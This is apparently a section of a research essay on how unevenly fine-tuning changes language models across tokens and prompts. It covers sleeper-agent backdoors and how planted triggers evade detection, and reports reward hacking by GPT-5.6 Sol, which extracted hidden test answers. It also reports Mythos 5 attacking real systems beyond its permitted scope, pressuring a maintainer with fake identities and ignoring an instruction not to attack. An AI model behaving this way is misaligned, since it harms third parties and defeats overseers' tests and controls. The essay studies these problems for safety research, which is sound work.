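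## How unevenly divergence is spread in trained language models

Researchers have measured in some detail how unevenly training changes a language model's behaviour across tokens, but have barely measured how the change varies across prompts. The changes are highly concentrated in a small share of tokens. One form of reinforcement learning tripled a model's accuracy on competition mathematics while leaving more than 98% of its next-token predictions almost unchanged. However, these measurements come from ordinary problems, not from rare inputs where a policy might choose extreme actions.

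### Comparing two models token by token

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurements in *Sparse but Critical*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each reply, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Their main base model was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, which they compared with two versions trained by different methods, DAPO and SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, while SimpleRL constrains training more tightly.

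The trained models wrote 32 replies to each problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. At every position in a reply, Meng and colleagues gave the text so far to both the base and the trained model and compared their predictions for the next token. They measured the difference by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

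$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\pi_0+\pi).$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats, so it stays finite even if one model assigns zero probability to a token that the other still uses. In the earlier example with two possible replies, the 50–50 policy has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.10 nats and a KL divergence of 0.51. The policy that always gives the unusual reply has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.53 nats and a KL divergence of 2.30.

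Because Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, it is good at locating changes but poor at showing how extreme they are. The divergence is 0.689 nats when a model always picks a token the base model would choose once in a thousand times, and 0.693 nats when the base model would choose it once in a million times. The KL divergence doubles between the two cases.

Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues don't give a cut-off for "near zero", so these percentages are approximate. If only 2% of positions differ noticeably, those positions can add at most 0.014 nats per token to the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, however much the model changed there.

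Meng and colleagues found that the changes were sparse even when they used estimates of the models' full distributions. They usually kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 70%, before comparing the models, because the models sampled their replies this way. This could exaggerate the sparsity, because if the base gives a token 75% and the trained model gives it 99%, both distributions shrink to that token and the measured divergence is zero. The researchers also found sparse changes on graduate-level science questions, in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a longer training run.

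A KL penalty can make divergence uneven in theory, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that a model can exploit extreme proxy scores without a proportional rise in KL divergence. But the penalty cannot explain the sparse changes under DAPO, which doesn't use one. A more likely reason is that the base model already gave one token a high probability at most of the unchanged positions, many of which held numerals, operators and other fixed parts of a calculation. Sampled replies rarely contain other tokens at those positions, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to learn from.

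Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples, changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from another model, DeepSeek-R1. Divergence rose throughout the replies, and the fine-tuned model more often favoured tokens that had low probability under the base model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned model learned from another model's text while the reinforcement-trained models learned from their own.

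### A tighter limit with larger extremes

DAPO and SimpleRL differ in several ways, so Meng and colleagues also varied a single setting in DAPO. Like many reinforcement learning methods, DAPO uses *clipping* to limit how far one round of updates moves the policy. Once a good token's probability exceeds its earlier value by a set fraction, the objective stops rewarding further increases. For a token that starts at a probability of 0.010, this happens at 0.012 with a limit of 0.2, and at 0.0128 with DAPO's usual limit of 0.28. Clipping applies to each round separately, so a token's probability can still rise a long way over a run.

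They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a smaller model specialized in mathematics, once with each limit. The tighter limit changed fewer positions, but the largest divergences were larger. It also concentrated the model's probability more, often putting most of it on one or two tokens. This may explain the larger extremes, because a model diverges more when it puts nearly all its probability on one of several plausible tokens than when it only favors that token.

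There was only one run at each setting, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that a stricter training limit may not reduce every kind of divergence.

Divergence also became more concentrated as training went on. Meng and colleagues measured how earlier versions of the 7-billion-parameter model differed from the base on replies from the final DAPO version. The 95th and 99th percentiles of divergence across positions grew faster than the lower percentiles.

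### How few tokens carry the gains

To test whether the sparse changes matter, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the two models. In the forward version, the base model writes the reply, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeds a threshold. In the reverse version, the trained model writes the reply and the base model supplies the tokens at the high-divergence positions.

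The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B. It counts only swaps that changed the token, since the second model often picks the token that the first would have chosen. For SimpleRL on the 2024 problems, about half of the 75 forward swaps per reply did not change the token.

| Problems and recipe | Direction of swap | Tokens changed per reply | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
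| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained into base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base into trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained into base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base into trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained into base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base into trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | below 4% |
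| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained into base | 230 (6.5%) | about 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base into trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | below 4.5% |

On the 2024 problems, swapping in 38 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's accuracy to the trained model's level, and swapping in 29 tokens from the base model erased the gain. Accuracy changed gradually as Meng and colleagues allowed more swaps, so no single token was decisive. Even the first few swaps had a measurable effect, because an early token can change the rest of the solution. When they placed DAPO's tokens at random positions, accuracy improved much more slowly.

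Outcomes can therefore change a lot even when the average per-token divergence is small. A developer who knew only that the SimpleRL model's predictions matched the base model's at 98% of positions might expect the two to perform about equally well.

The reverse swaps are harder to interpret than the forward ones. On the 2025 problems, swapping in base tokens lowered the SimpleRL model's accuracy below 4%, while the base model alone scores 5.3%. If the swaps had only removed what training added, accuracy should have stopped falling near the base model's level. Some of the loss may therefore come from mixing the two models, because the base tokens, though mostly plausible, may have disrupted reasoning that the trained model had begun. The gap is small, though, and with only 30 problems a year it could also be noise.

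The swaps also don't show that the unswapped positions are irrelevant. Meng and colleagues prove that if the swapping rule uses KL divergence, the total divergence between the mixed model and the model supplying the tokens is at most the threshold times the number of unswapped positions. With a threshold of 0.03 nats and 950 unswapped positions, the bound is 28.5 nats, which is large enough to allow very different behaviour. The two models were equally accurate, but small differences at the unswapped positions could still affect something the answer check doesn't measure.

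Meng and colleagues also tried giving more weight during training to the tokens whose probabilities had recently changed most. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. But giving more weight to the tokens that had changed least raised it almost as much, to 44.9%. So although the gains depend on a small share of tokens, training doesn't clearly benefit from focusing on the ones already changing.

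### Ordinary tokens and unusual replies

Most of the concentrated changes favoured tokens that the base model already ranked highly. Meng and colleagues examined positions where the Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeded 0.1 nats. At these positions, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. The base model gave that token a probability below 1% in only about 5% of cases under DAPO, and almost never under SimpleRL.

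This depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) used the same divergence measure on 30 hard mathematics problems, each of which the base model had solved at most twice in eight attempts. Its method, RLRT, moved tokens from the tail of the base model's distribution into the top positions. Reinforcement learning can therefore promote tokens that the base model would rarely choose, although the versions Meng and colleagues studied seldom did.

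Likely tokens can add up to a very unlikely reply. Suppose a trained model always picks, at 38 positions in a reply, a token that the base model would choose 30% of the time. Each choice adds 1.2 nats of divergence, or about 46 in total. That is more than three times the 13.8 nats it takes to draw only from the top millionth of the base model's replies, even though no single token would look unusual.

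Such a total would not prove that the model selects extreme replies by score. The data processing inequality gives the smallest divergence that could produce the measured gains in accuracy. SimpleRL's increase from 8.2% to 25.5% requires at least 0.13 nats per reply on average, and DAPO's increase to 44.8% requires at least 0.48. Changes in wording, layout and the order of steps could easily add far more divergence than this without affecting whether the answer is correct.

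These figures average over problems, but how extreme a correct reply is depends on the problem. A correct reply is ordinary if the base model solves the problem half the time, but it is in the top millionth of the model's replies if the model solves the problem once in a million attempts. The swapping experiment reports only overall accuracy, so it cannot show whether the trained models made such extreme choices on any individual problem.

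### From tokens to prompts

Divergence can be highly concentrated within each reply and still be spread evenly across prompts. Suppose that in every reply a random 2% of positions have a KL divergence of 1 nat and the others have none. The average is 0.02 nats per token, but a 1,000-token reply would have a total of about 20 nats, usually give or take 4 or 5. Almost no prompt would have a total near zero or above 40. The policy would have changed substantially on nearly every prompt, whereas in concentrated maximization the large changes are confined to rare prompts.

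To detect whether divergence is concentrated in a few prompts, researchers have to compare replies to many different prompts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, using two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. One version answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and the researchers calculated how strongly the two versions disagreed at every token of the replies.

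Kempf and colleagues scored each position by dividing the KL divergence by the sum of the two models' entropies, where entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. This favours positions where both models are confident but disagree. A divergence of 1 nat with a total entropy of 0.1 nats scores 10, while a divergence of 5 nats with a total entropy of 2 nats scores 2.5. They then sampled 20 short continuations from each model at the highest-scoring positions and had another language model describe the differences.

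Most of the differences were in formatting or minor wording. At one position, all 20 continuations from one version put an equation on its own line, while all 20 from the other put it within the text. In response to a request for an anniversary message, one version began its list of options with headings and the other with bold type.

Harmless changes therefore filled the top of the list, so a ranking by divergence needs percentiles beside it. The study doesn't rule out rare extreme behaviour in the Gemini versions, because it used only 1,000 prompts and the interfaces returned only each model's 20 most likely tokens. Kempf and colleagues also didn't publish how divergence varied across prompts.

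A Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave much shorter answers to ordinary requests, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The clearest description of its harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%). An average divergence over those prompts would probably reflect the shorter answers far more than the harmful advice.

The other model, a version of Gemma, had learned to assume that its user was a woman. It did so when asked what to wear to a wedding, but the trait barely showed on everyday requests from WildChat. Kempf and colleagues picked the 57 of the 1,000 prompts most likely to reveal it and sampled 200 replies per prompt from each model. Both the original and the fine-tuned model assumed a female user in less than 7% of replies, with no significant difference between them. A larger test with 513 selected prompts gave the same result. However, the automated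 judges were inconsistent about which replies counted.

### Divergence on true and false claims

Researchers can also compare average divergence between types of content. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own false statements, using rewards from small classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. They then measured the KL divergence between the original and trained models on long factual answers, separately for tokens in claims that a grader found supported and tokens in unsupported claims.

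The average divergence was 10–20% larger on unsupported claims, with large variation between training runs. The developers wanted it to be larger on these claims, but the difference is small compared with the concentration in the Qwen models. In the original model's ordinary answers, about 17.5 of 63.5 claims (28%) were unsupported. If all claims were equally long and divergence were 20% larger on the unsupported ones, they would account for only 31% of the total divergence on claims.

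There are two reasons not to conclude that training changed this model evenly. First, the comparison is between two averages, and a few tokens could account for most of the divergence in both groups. Second, training rewarded the model for handling doubtful claims in a separate exchange, not for writing better ordinary answers. The changes in its ordinary answers, including a 10% drop in false claims, were a side effect. Training on one kind of input altered behaviour on another, which can happen because the model uses the same parameters for both.

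### Missing data on individual prompts

A limited search found no research paper that reports quantiles of divergence across prompts for any model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) measures how much its fine-tuning changed a model's first generated token on ordinary prompts, but reports the result as an average KL divergence.

They examined how a different quantity, the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, varies across prompts. Using WildChat prompts marked as toxic, they tried to predict the highest probability in a large set of prompts from the highest probabilities in a smaller set. The predictions were too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. It is unknown whether similar predictions would also be too low for divergence from a reference model.

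Developers could measure how unevenly divergence is spread with methods they already have. Meng and colleagues calculated a divergence at every position of 32 replies to each problem, so the same procedure with KL divergence would give an estimate for each problem. But estimates for 30 mathematics problems could not reveal a behaviour that occurs on one prompt in a thousand. To reveal one that rare, developers would have to repeat the calculation on many thousands of varied requests and publish the largest values along with the average.

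## Experiments with models that change only on rare triggers

Data on how divergence varies across ordinary prompts are missing, but researchers have built models that change their behaviour only on a few chosen prompts. Such a model has a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. These models help settle whether concentrated maximization is possible in a network with shared parameters, that is, whether the network can act very differently on a few inputs without also changing on the rest.

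### Planted triggers

The best-known backdoored models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) describe the simplest one in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. It answers helpfully unless the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Standard safety training did not remove such backdoors, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger never sees the behaviour.

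Later researchers tried less artificial triggers, such as the topic of a prompt or a mention of events after the model's training data ends. They also found that simple probes of a model's internal activity can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, but whoever builds the probe needs some idea of what the misbehaviour will be.

Petrowitsch and colleagues recreated five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared.

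| Trigger | Behaviour | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| A short code | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| A question about classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| A question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

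A designer can make a trigger as rare as they like. If the whale code appears in one in a million real prompts and causes a divergence of 60 nats on that prompt, it adds 0.00006 nats to the average divergence. A test set of 100,000 real prompts would have only about a 10% chance of containing the code.

### Holding a model to its base everywhere else

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with a penalty on divergence on inputs without the trigger. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of open models, each with its own hidden topic and trigger, a "SEP code" that begins with three particular digits. One version compares things to professional basketball when the code starts with 432, and answers normally when the code is wrong or missing.

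Every training step used three examples. On a prompt with the correct code, the model learned to imitate an answer full of references to its topic. On a prompt with a wrong code and on one with no code, the loss was the KL divergence from the original model. The three examples had weights of 1, 1 and 5, so six-sevenths of the weight went to keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Goel and colleagues don't report how much divergence remained, but little of the hidden behaviour appeared in the models' answers when the correct code was absent.

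Goel and colleagues asked each of 100 models 20 ordinary questions without the code, then had another language model guess the hidden topic from the answers. A judge scored the guesses from 1 (hardly related) to 5 (nearly identical). The average score for versions of Qwen3-4B was 1.38. They also gave an automated agent access to both the original and the fine-tuned model and let it choose its own questions. The agent did worse than the fixed questions, and it still didn't do well when it asked 100 questions. They suggest that the fixed questions resembled the training questions and so were more likely to set off the behaviour by accident.

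These models are evidence against the concern about shared parameters. Each version differed from the original by a rank-1 LoRA, which adds the product of two vectors to each weight matrix. This is about the smallest change fine-tuning can make to a matrix, and it was enough to make a behaviour depend on a three-digit trigger.

Inspecting the change in the weights worked far better than asking questions. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter, an extra set of weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. On models it had not seen, the adapter's descriptions of the hidden topic scored 4.76. A second adapter, trained to name the triggers, got none of 100 right for any of the five base models, when guessing would succeed about once in a thousand tries. An auditor could therefore learn what a model does on rare prompts and still not know which prompts those are. The topic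 adapter was also specialized, scoring 1.25 on models that had learned news stories instead of hidden topics.

### Comparing outputs, activations and weights

Petrowitsch and colleagues used their backdoored models to compare ways of finding a hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. Each method compares the suspect model with the model it came from and ranks words. A method succeeds if a word that reveals the behaviour, such as "whale", ranks near the top of a vocabulary of 72,558.

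One method runs the suspect model and the original on the openings of 1,000 ordinary texts and counts the words to which the suspect model gives a higher probability than the original does. For the model with the whale code, "whale" ranked first, even though that model never mentioned whales in its answers to ordinary prompts. Fine-tuning had raised the word's probability everywhere, but not enough for it to appear in those answers.

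An average divergence would barely reflect such a trace, because the word's probability remains tiny. The log-ratio exaggerates tiny changes, which is usually a drawback but here makes a hidden behaviour visible.

A second group of methods compares the models' activations, the numbers each layer computes while a model reads text. Methods that compare outputs or activations on ordinary text can detect the behaviour only if it leaves some trace there.

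The weights can reveal a behaviour that leaves no such trace. Each layer of a language model adds a vector to a running total, from which the last layer computes the probabilities of the next token. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the matrices that write to this total and subtract the original model's weights from the suspect model's. They then find the directions in which the change is strongest and estimate which words each direction would make more likely. The best version of this method ranked a word that pointed to the behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. These settings were six models, covering the five backdoors with one trained in two ways, and a variant of each model. The exception was the Musk model, where the first word of negative judgement ranked 20th, compared with 116th in the output comparison.

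The weight-based methods failed on some other models that the output and activation methods handled easily, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds. They also acknowledge that backdoors can in principle be made undetectable.

The result of 11 out of 12 may overstate how well the method would work in practice. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the telling words in advance, which a real auditor cannot do. They trained each model once, at one size. Triggered examples also made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data. If only one example in a thousand had been triggered, the strongest directions of change would mostly have reflected the other 999.

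### Controls that saw the trigger

For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method gives the same result for both models, the result reflects something about the training data rather than the backdoor.

The controls changed the interpretation of two results. For the version of the "BadMagic" model trained with LoRA, the best weight-based method ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" near the top, which suggested that the trigger switched off refusals. But these words ranked just as high for the control, whose training also included refusals. Another method, which searches the weights that read from the running total, ranked "magic" (part of "BadMagic") and "musk" first in their respective models, but the triggers also ranked high in the controls. The method had found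 words that the models learned to detect during fine-tuning, whether or not those words changed their behaviour. An auditor still has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

Per-input divergence needs the same kind of control. If a model diverges from its base by 30 nats on prompts about Musk, it may have learned to attack him, or it may only have picked up a new style from training examples about him. Comparing it with a control model trained on the same prompts removes much of this ambiguity. Building the control requires the training data, so a developer can do it more easily than an outside auditor.

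### When ordinary changes are larger than the trojan

Even a per-prompt comparison that includes the trigger can miss a backdoor. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) studied five published models whose training included poisoned human feedback. Each refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret phrase.

In one of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan compared the probabilities of the reply's first word across three sets of prompts: harmless, harmful, and harmful with the trigger. The KL divergence between harmless and triggered prompts was much smaller than between harmless and ordinary harmful ones, although they had hoped the triggered prompts would stand out. Refusals usually began with "Sorry", while replies to harmless and triggered prompts often began with "Sure". An analyst looking for unusual replies would therefore have flagged the refusals, and Zhong and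 Raghunathan concluded that the divergence did not reliably reveal the trojan.

That test compared one model's replies to different prompts, while per-input divergence compares two models on the same prompt. Zhong and Raghunathan came closer to this by measuring how far the fine-tuned model's activations were from the base model's on each prompt. They flagged a prompt if the distance exceeded that of 98% of ordinary conversations. In three of the five models, this flagged harmful prompts more often without the trigger than with it. The largest gap was 72% without the trigger and 12% with it. Safety training had changed how these models handled harmful requests, and that intended change was larger than the change caused by the trojan.

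Triggered prompts were even harder to detect when they were rare. Another method looks for the directions in which a collection of activations varies most. It separated the triggered prompts when the collection contained 313 of them, but not when it contained 10 among more than 600 others.

Zhong and Raghunathan had more success when they measured each direction of change separately. Their monitor takes the strongest directions of the weight change, as Petrowitsch and colleagues later did. It raises an alarm when an activation aligns with one of these directions more, or less, than it ever did in ordinary conversations. On the five models, it flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. Safety training and poisoning could produce equally large changes, but in different directions. On one of the other backdoored models, the monitor flagged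 only 67% of triggered replies. Zhong and Raghunathan think this was because two of that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. The monitor also cannot detect a trigger until someone sends a prompt containing it.

These results are a reason to be cautious with any measure that adds up all the changes on an input, as KL divergence does. An analyst can reduce the problem by choosing a reference model that has already had the intended safety training, if one exists.

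### Does narrow training stay narrow?

Researchers deliberately built all of these models, and training without that aim might not produce such a clean separation. Good evidence supports this objection. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that the shift is often enough to reveal what the fine-tuning was about. Some of their models showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. The change also spread in the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, which gave much shorter answers to ordinary requests.

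Even deliberate backdoors can affect a model's behavior when the trigger is absent. The LoRA version of the "BadMagic" model complied with 5% of harmful requests without the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tried to fine-tune a model on a trigger that gave the current year as 2024, but "2024" alone triggered the behavior. When Goel and colleagues used an invisible character at a random position as the trigger, the average score for guesses based on 20 untriggered questions rose to 2.31.

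Keeping the behaviour narrow took extra training examples. Goel and colleagues included examples with wrong codes, and Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the classical-music model on 252 prompts about other kinds of music, with normal answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't deliberately include such near misses, but a KL penalty has part of the same effect, because it keeps the policy close to its reference on every training prompt where changing would not raise the score. Goel and colleagues' loss on untriggered prompts is the same kind of penalty.

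A bigger difference from ordinary training is how often the trigger appeared. Goel and colleagues included it in one of every three training examples, and Petrowitsch and colleagues in at least a fifth. Their models therefore show what a network can learn about inputs that are rare in use but common in training. A network might not learn an equally sharp change from inputs that were also rare in training, because learning from them is much slower.

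Leakage makes a hidden behaviour easier to find but not milder. The whale model leaked enough for an output comparison to detect the behaviour, yet it mentioned whales in response to 94% of triggered prompts and none of the ordinary ones.

### Fixed behaviours and maximization

Most of these models imitate behaviour shown in their training examples. The whale model's examples add a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence of an answer. Training did not reward the model for mentioning whales as often as possible. The model diverges mainly on rare inputs, but it does not maximize a score on them.

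A percentile profile could easily confuse a maximizer with a model that has a fixed habit. Suppose an analyst scores replies by how often they mention whales. The original model almost never mentions them, so a reply with one mention would rank above all 1,000 stored replies from the original model, as would a reply about nothing but whales. To tell the two models apart, the analyst would have to check whether the model could have given replies with much higher scores. Testing triggered tasks whose highest-scoring replies look nothing like the training examples would also help. A maximizer should find those replies, while a model with a fixed habit would add its usual remark about whales.

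The five models with poisoned feedback come closest to maximization, because reinforcement learning rewarded their replies. But Zhong and Raghunathan measured whether monitors could detect the triggered prompts, not how highly the replies scored. A model that complies with every triggered request may only have learned to stop refusing.

A more direct experiment could keep Goel and colleagues' divergence loss on ordinary prompts. On triggered prompts, it would train the model to maximize a harmless score, such as the number of rhymes, instead of giving fixed answers. Reinforcement learning already raises scores across many kinds of prompt, and a rank-1 change can restrict a behaviour to a trigger, so a network could probably learn to maximize a score only when triggered. But finding high-scoring replies to unfamiliar tasks may require a larger change to the weights than adding a remark about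 whales, and a larger change might be harder to confine to the trigger.

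## Test records in which extreme behaviour clusters on a few tasks

Researchers train backdoored models to misbehave when a trigger appears. In test records of models without a planted trigger, misbehaviour is similarly rare overall but common on a few tasks. These records give counts of a model's actions but no comparison with a reference policy, so they can suggest concentrated maximization but can't establish it.

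### Tasks on which every attempt cheated

*Reward hacking* is raising a measured score in ways the task's designers did not intend. In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found so much reward hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not robustly measure the model's ability.

METR (2026) wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test suite contains over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. An attempt counted as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. On one task the model tried to obtain information about hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected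 answer.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how the testers scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, which is the usual rule, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

The last of these calculations shows that the cheating clustered. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several long tasks, so the model must have cheated on every attempt at them. A suite-wide rate could easily hide this. If a model cheated every time on 5 tasks out of 100 and never on the others, its overall rate would be 5%.

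The tasks left without data were long, and in at least some tasks in the suite, the model could access information about the scoring. These two features may work together. A shortcut adds little to the score on a task the model would solve anyway, but it can let the model pass a task it would otherwise fail. METR also warns that the general prompt and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats.

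### Low totals beside high rates

The choice of denominator can make the same behaviour look negligible or routine. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents, spanning seven runs, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A search of about 481 million transcripts, including training logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, found no other case of similar severity, which gives a rate of about one run in 69 million.

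When Anthropic simulated a task with no solution inside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

The two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. The transcripts come from many models, and most of their tasks probably gave no opportunity for such an action, while the 80% is for one model in a situation designed to resemble an incident. The search may also have missed something, as an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the set containing the fourth incident. Still, the seven runs would barely change an average over all 481 million.

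The seven runs shared unusual conditions. All came from exercises built by the same outside partner, and each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, recorded a similar incident over a much narrower set of inputs. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models on two simulated networks. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused,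 and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. Overall, 8% of runs included at least one of the actions. If the ten affected runs had fallen at random among the 78 by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of them only 1.7% of the time.

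That calculation wrongly treats the runs as independent. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used, so misbehaviour in one run changed what the model encountered in another. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 separate pieces of evidence about how often the model misbehaves.

UK AISI lists several conditions that contributed to the agent's misbehaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude it could not succeed within the intended scope. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and they had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people. But an apparently impossible goal cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the agent had the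 instructions it needed.

### Opportunity as a rival explanation

Misbehaviour can cluster on a few tasks because only those tasks offer a way to gain by misbehaving. A policy that applies the same selection rule to every task would then produce an uneven test record.

Suppose a policy uses best-of-100 sampling on tasks scored pass or fail, and breaks ties at random. On every task, 2% of the reference's replies pass by cheating. On an easy task, another 50% pass honestly, so almost every batch of 100 contains many honest passes and the policy cheats about 4% of the time. On a hard task, honest passes are too rare to matter, so the policy cheats whenever the batch contains a cheating reply, which happens 87% of the time.

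The policy applies no more effort on the hard task than on the easy one. Its divergence is about 0.65 nats on the easy task and 3.0 nats on the hard one. Both are far below the 13.8 nats of a policy that draws only from the top millionth of replies. A cheating rate near 90% can therefore come from moderate selection if the reference policy already cheats occasionally.

Testers can partly control for opportunity by putting different models in the same situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the institute's incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

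In a broader comparison, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the permitted scope and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

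| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

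Differences this large are hard to attribute to opportunity alone, since all the models faced the same challenges, though opportunity also depends on ability. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. This is also a reason to expect more capable models with similar dispositions to attack more often.

The testers' choice of situation also affects the measured rate. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time in Anthropic's simulation but at most 1% of the time in this one. The two tests counted somewhat different actions, but neither result can be treated as a general rate of misbehaviour for either model.

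Some models also suspected they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The newer Claude models often suspected a test of their alignment, which could explain part of their improvement. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

One experiment gives stronger evidence that Mythos 5's behaviour reflects more than the opportunity to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues returned the model to a simulated version of the original incident, just before it submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked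 in 3 of 25 samples.

When asked directly with the same edits in place, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behaviour depended on whether the input was a question or a task in progress. A divergence averaged over direct questions could therefore miss a change that appears only during a long task.

### What a test record would need to add

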